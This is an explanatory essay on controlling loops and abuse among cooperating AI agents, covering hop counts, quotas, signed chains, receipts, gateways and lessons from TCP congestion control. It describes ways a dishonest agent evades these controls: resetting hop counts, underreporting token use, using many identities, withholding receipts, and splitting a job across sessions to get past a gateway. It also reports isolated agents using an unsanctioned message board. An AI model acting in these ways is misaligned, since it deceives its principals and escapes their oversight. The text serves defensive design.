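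A signature restricts what the hotel agent can write, but the hotel agent can leave out the signed chain and rely on its own contract with the tool's operator. It can also call services run by dishonest operators. The booking agent controls only how much work it sends, how long it waits and how much it pays.

Hop counts are still worth having because most of the loops described so far are accidents between agents that would pass on a count if they had one, and a count stops these loops early.

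### A hotel agent that resets the count

In the branching version of the three-agent cycle, the number of calls doubles on every six-second lap. With honest counting and a depth limit of five, the cycle would end on its second lap. Now suppose the hotel agent writes 1 on every call it makes:

```
                                  true hop   hop received
call 1   assistant → booking      1          1
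call 2   booking   → hotel        2          2
call 3   hotel     → package      3          1
call 4   package   → booking      4          2
call 5   booking   → hotel        5          3
call 6   hotel     → package      6          1
```

No agent receives a hop above 3, so the depth limit has no effect. If the hotel agent also makes one room search per task, the tool gets 1,023 searches in the first minute and more than a million in the second minute.

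A per-caller quota stops this growth without any information about the loop. With the earlier limit of 60 calls a minute per caller, the booking agent still starts refusing the package agent's calls in the fifth lap. If the room search has the same limit, it answers at most 60 searches a minute for the hotel agent, even if that agent invents extra ones.

The loop continues, but a second quota of 5,000 searches a day would cut it off after about 83 minutes. The hotel company's other travellers would then be unable to search for rooms until the next day, unless the operator intervened.

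The quotas also limit how much traffic a false hop count can cause. Suppose every honest agent makes at most three calls per task and refuses any call above hop 5. If the hotel agent correctly sends the package agent a hop count of 3, that call can start a tree of 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 calls, but a false count of 1 raises the maximum to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121. If a branch returns to the hotel agent, it can reset the count again, but its next call to the package agent counts against the same quota. With a quota of 60 calls a minute, the hotel agent can therefore cause at most 60 × 121 = 7,260 calls a minute through the package agent. In general, the bound is *q*(1 + *b* + … + *b*ᵈ⁻¹) for a quota *q*, a fan-out limit *b* and a depth limit *d*, summed over all the honest agents that accept the hotel agent's calls.

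That is far more than a booking needs, but it is finite, and it depends only on settings that honest companies control.

In this example, the booking agent counts the calls against the package agent, whose only mistake was trusting the hotel agent. The package agent may then be unable to reach the booking agent for its other customers. This gives the package company a reason to set a quota for the hotel agent, which is the right place for one.

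Contracts can assign responsibility in the same way. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that each agent answer to its direct customer for everything its subcontractors do. If the hotel agent's work causes the assistant's company a loss, that company claims against the booking company, which claims against the hotel company. Nobody has to identify every party in the tree, but each company must be able to pay and to prove its own claim.

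### How the internet handled uncooperative senders

The internet faced a similar problem because TCP, the protocol that carries much of its traffic, depends on each sender's software to limit how much it sends. When a TCP sender loses a packet, it cuts the amount of data it may have in transit by at least half. It then raises that amount by at most one packet per round trip. These rules date from 1988, after a series of collapses in which the network was busy but delivered little.

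Floyd and Fall (1999), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, simulated three TCP connections sharing a link with a stream that never slowed down when the link was congested. As the stream sent faster, the TCP connections backed off and left it most of the link. The result was worse when the stream's next link was too slow for it, because routers dropped most of its packets there after they had already used capacity on the shared link.

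Quotas set only at tools have the same weakness. By the time the room search refuses a call, the agents above it may already have run their models several times. Each agent needs its own quota for its callers so that it can refuse a request before starting work on it.

The party that receives the data can cheat as well. In *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver*, Savage, Cardwell and colleagues (1999) found simple attacks that let a receiver make a standard sender transmit arbitrarily fast. In one, the receiver acknowledges data before it has arrived, so the network appears fast to the sender. The attack works even though the sender follows the specification, because the specification relies on honest feedback. Savage and colleagues also showed that a change to TCP could remove the problem.

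An agent can exploit an honest peer by misreporting its use. If a hotel agent reports a tenth of the tokens it used, a booking agent that divides its budget correctly will keep sending it work. The booking agent should rely on a count that the hotel agent can't falsify, such as the number of tasks the booking agent has sent.

A later IETF draft cites a result from Savage and colleagues in which the attack halved the time needed to download a file over a real network. Despite this benefit, the draft reports no evidence that any TCP software was exploiting such attacks at the time. That is mildly encouraging for agent protocols, although only a few vendors wrote most of the TCP software in use, while many more companies write agents.

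### Tests for routers

Floyd and Fall didn't want to replace voluntary restraint. They wanted routers to make cheating less attractive, by restricting a heavy stream during congestion if it failed one of three tests:

1. **It sends faster than TCP would.** A TCP sender with packets of *B* bytes, a round trip of *R* seconds and a loss rate of *p* can send at most about 1.22*B*/(*R*√*p*) bytes a second. With 1,500-byte packets, a round trip of 0.1 seconds and 1% loss, that is 183,000 bytes a second.
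2. **It doesn't slow down.** By the same formula, a sender should halve its rate when the loss rate quadruples. In their example test, a stream fails if the loss rate has more than quadrupled and it still sends at 90% or more of its old rate.
3. **It takes too large a share.** With *n* streams losing packets, the threshold is ln(3*n*)/*n* of the traffic, or about 34% for ten streams. The stream's rate must also be high for the level of congestion.

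The first test is hard to apply because a router doesn't know a stream's round-trip time. A stream can fail the third test while following every rule, so Floyd and Fall recommended only reducing it to the rate of the other streams. For streams that fail either of the first two, they also considered setting a lower rate than a compliant stream would get. This gives senders a reason to comply, but it also punishes compliant senders that the router misjudges.

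They warned that these tests can catch a few offenders among mostly compliant senders but can't protect a network where most senders ignore the rules. Such a network would have to reserve capacity along the whole path before letting a packet in. The equivalent for agents is a shared budget that every tool checks before starting work.

Router controls took time to deploy. *Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000) still cites a recommendation to keep designing ways for routers to deal with unresponsive streams. *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control in Networks with Fairness-Enforcing Routers* (McCullough, Raghavan and Snoeren) later describes network operators as increasingly using fair queuing and other controls against greedy senders. Fair queuing gives each stream its own share of a link. It is closer to a per-caller quota than to the first two tests, because the router doesn't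 have to judge whether anyone is following the rules.

### Slowing or refusing a caller

The second test is easy to adapt to agents. When the room search is busy, it can pick a caller with a large share of the traffic, refuse one call with `Retry-After: 20` and record whether the caller waits 20 seconds. If the caller returns after five, the operator can cut its quota from 60 calls a minute to 10, and restore it once the caller waits as long as asked. One early return isn't enough evidence that the caller ignores limits, because another copy of the same agent may have sent the second call. Floyd and Fall suggested a similar experiment, in which a router deliberately drops more of one stream's packets to see whether it slows down.

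Refusing a peer altogether also has a precedent. A 1984 internet document, quoted in a draft by Floyd, called ignoring a slow-down signal "grounds for action by a gateway to disconnect a host", but noted that this was difficult to detect.

A receiver can also refuse callers that leave out a required hop count. This catches outdated and careless software, but a dishonest agent will report a count of 1. Asking for something the caller can't make up is more useful. For example, the room search could allow 60 calls a minute to callers with a valid signed chain and 10 to everyone else. Older clients would still work, and their developers would have a reason to update them. However, the operator may lose business to a competitor that doesn't ask for a chain.

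### One company with many identities

Per-caller quotas depend on what counts as one caller. If each credential counts, a hotel company with ten credentials can make 600 calls a minute instead of 60. Floyd and Fall's simulations show how quickly this can weaken a limit. A router gave each of four streams an equal share of a link. When one stream was uncooperative, this held it to about a quarter of the link, and the network delivered almost as much as before. Useful traffic fell to 35% of normal when three of the four were uncooperative.

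Authentication is necessary here but not sufficient. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from a project that builds identity software for agents, describes credentials that another company can verify without prior contact. An organisation can base these credentials on its existing login system or issue its own. AGNTCY notes that verification establishes where a credential came from, and that whether to trust the issuer is a separate decision. A dishonest company could therefore issue a thousand credentials that all pass verification.

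The current MCP revision makes it easier for clients to connect to services they haven't registered with in advance. It recommends that such a client identify itself by a web address where it publishes its details and public keys. The service can then set one quota per domain rather than per client. But domains are cheap, and a new identity costs only as much as a new domain name.

An operator has a few ways to make extra identities less useful:

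- It can charge a company it has a contract with, however many agents that company runs.
- It can put all unknown callers into one shared quota. A new identity then adds nothing to the total, but a flood from one stranger crowds out the rest.
- It can ask for a deposit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents lock up a small sum with each bid for work, so that a hundred false bidders would need a hundred deposits. Small honest companies have to find the money too.

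### Signed claims and unsigned fields

A request may contain both a signed credential and unsigned fields that any agent along the way could have changed. The receiver needs a rule for handling conflicts between them.

Solace's Agent Mesh has a safeguard against falsified permissions. The component that takes the user's request signs a token listing what the user may do. For historical reasons, an unsigned part of the message can contain a similar list. A compromised agent could forward a genuine token with a longer unsigned list, so the receiving agent grants only permissions that appear in the token. It accepts a shorter unsigned list as a restriction, but if the list is longer, it drops the extra permissions and logs a warning. Solace plans a stricter mode that rejects any mismatch.

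AGNTCY applies the same principle to an A2A extension in which a caller would declare the operation it wants. AGNTCY calls the declaration "a constraint the caller accepts, not a capability it asserts".

The receiver uses an unsigned hop value only if it is stricter than the signed one. It applies an unsigned `maxHop` only if it is lower than the signed limit, and an unsigned `hop` only if it is higher than the count proved by the signed chain. For example, if the chain proves that a request has made at least three hops, the receiver should ignore a `hop` of 1 and accept a `hop` of 4.

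An unsigned field can then only make a limit stricter. A dishonest agent could still make the request fail by setting `hop` to 20, but it could do that more easily by not forwarding it.

### Signed receipts

A receipt is a signed record of work done. In the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues propose, the booking agent checks the hotel agent's work and signs a summary, which might include the resources used. It sends this to the assistant with the hotel agent's own signed statement. The assistant monitors how well the booking agent monitors the hotel agent, perhaps with the help of an outside auditor, but doesn't monitor the hotel agent itself.

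If the booking agent signs a false summary, the signature prevents it from later denying that it signed, but doesn't make the summary more accurate. A receipt from the room search tool is better evidence of how often the hotel agent called it, because the tool's operator counted the calls itself.

Even those receipts prove only that certain calls took place, not that there were no others. The hotel agent could make 400 searches and submit only four receipts. The operator could put a running total in each receipt, such as "search 400 for trip 81", but the hotel agent could hold back the latest receipts or spread its searches over invented trips. To detect unreported searches, the booking company would need the operator's own total, but the hotel company may not want its customer to know which supplier it uses.

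A2A also has no standard place for a chain of signatures, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, so companies would need an extension.

### Gateways and what they cost

A company can't make another company's agent honest, but it can enforce limits without relying on its own agent to obey them. If all of an agent's calls have to pass through a gateway, the gateway can count them and refuse any over the limit, whatever the model requests. AGNTCY's software checks its rules at each call, not when it issues a token, so an operator who blocks a tool can stop the next call to it.

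Muruaga tested a gateway of this kind against 24 attack variants, assuming the attacker knew its design. The gateway blocked 23, including an attempt to exceed the delegation depth limit. The successful attack split a job across two sessions that were each acceptable on their own. Muruaga also designed the attacks, so the result is useful mainly for showing that failure.

The gateway also made the agent less useful. In 949 test cases that combined a user's task with an attack, the share of completed tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused them all. Many of the gateway's rules concern which actions an agent may combine, so a gateway that only counted calls would probably interfere less.

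Protocol limits don't cover messages that agents exchange outside the protocol. In August 2026, for example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board.
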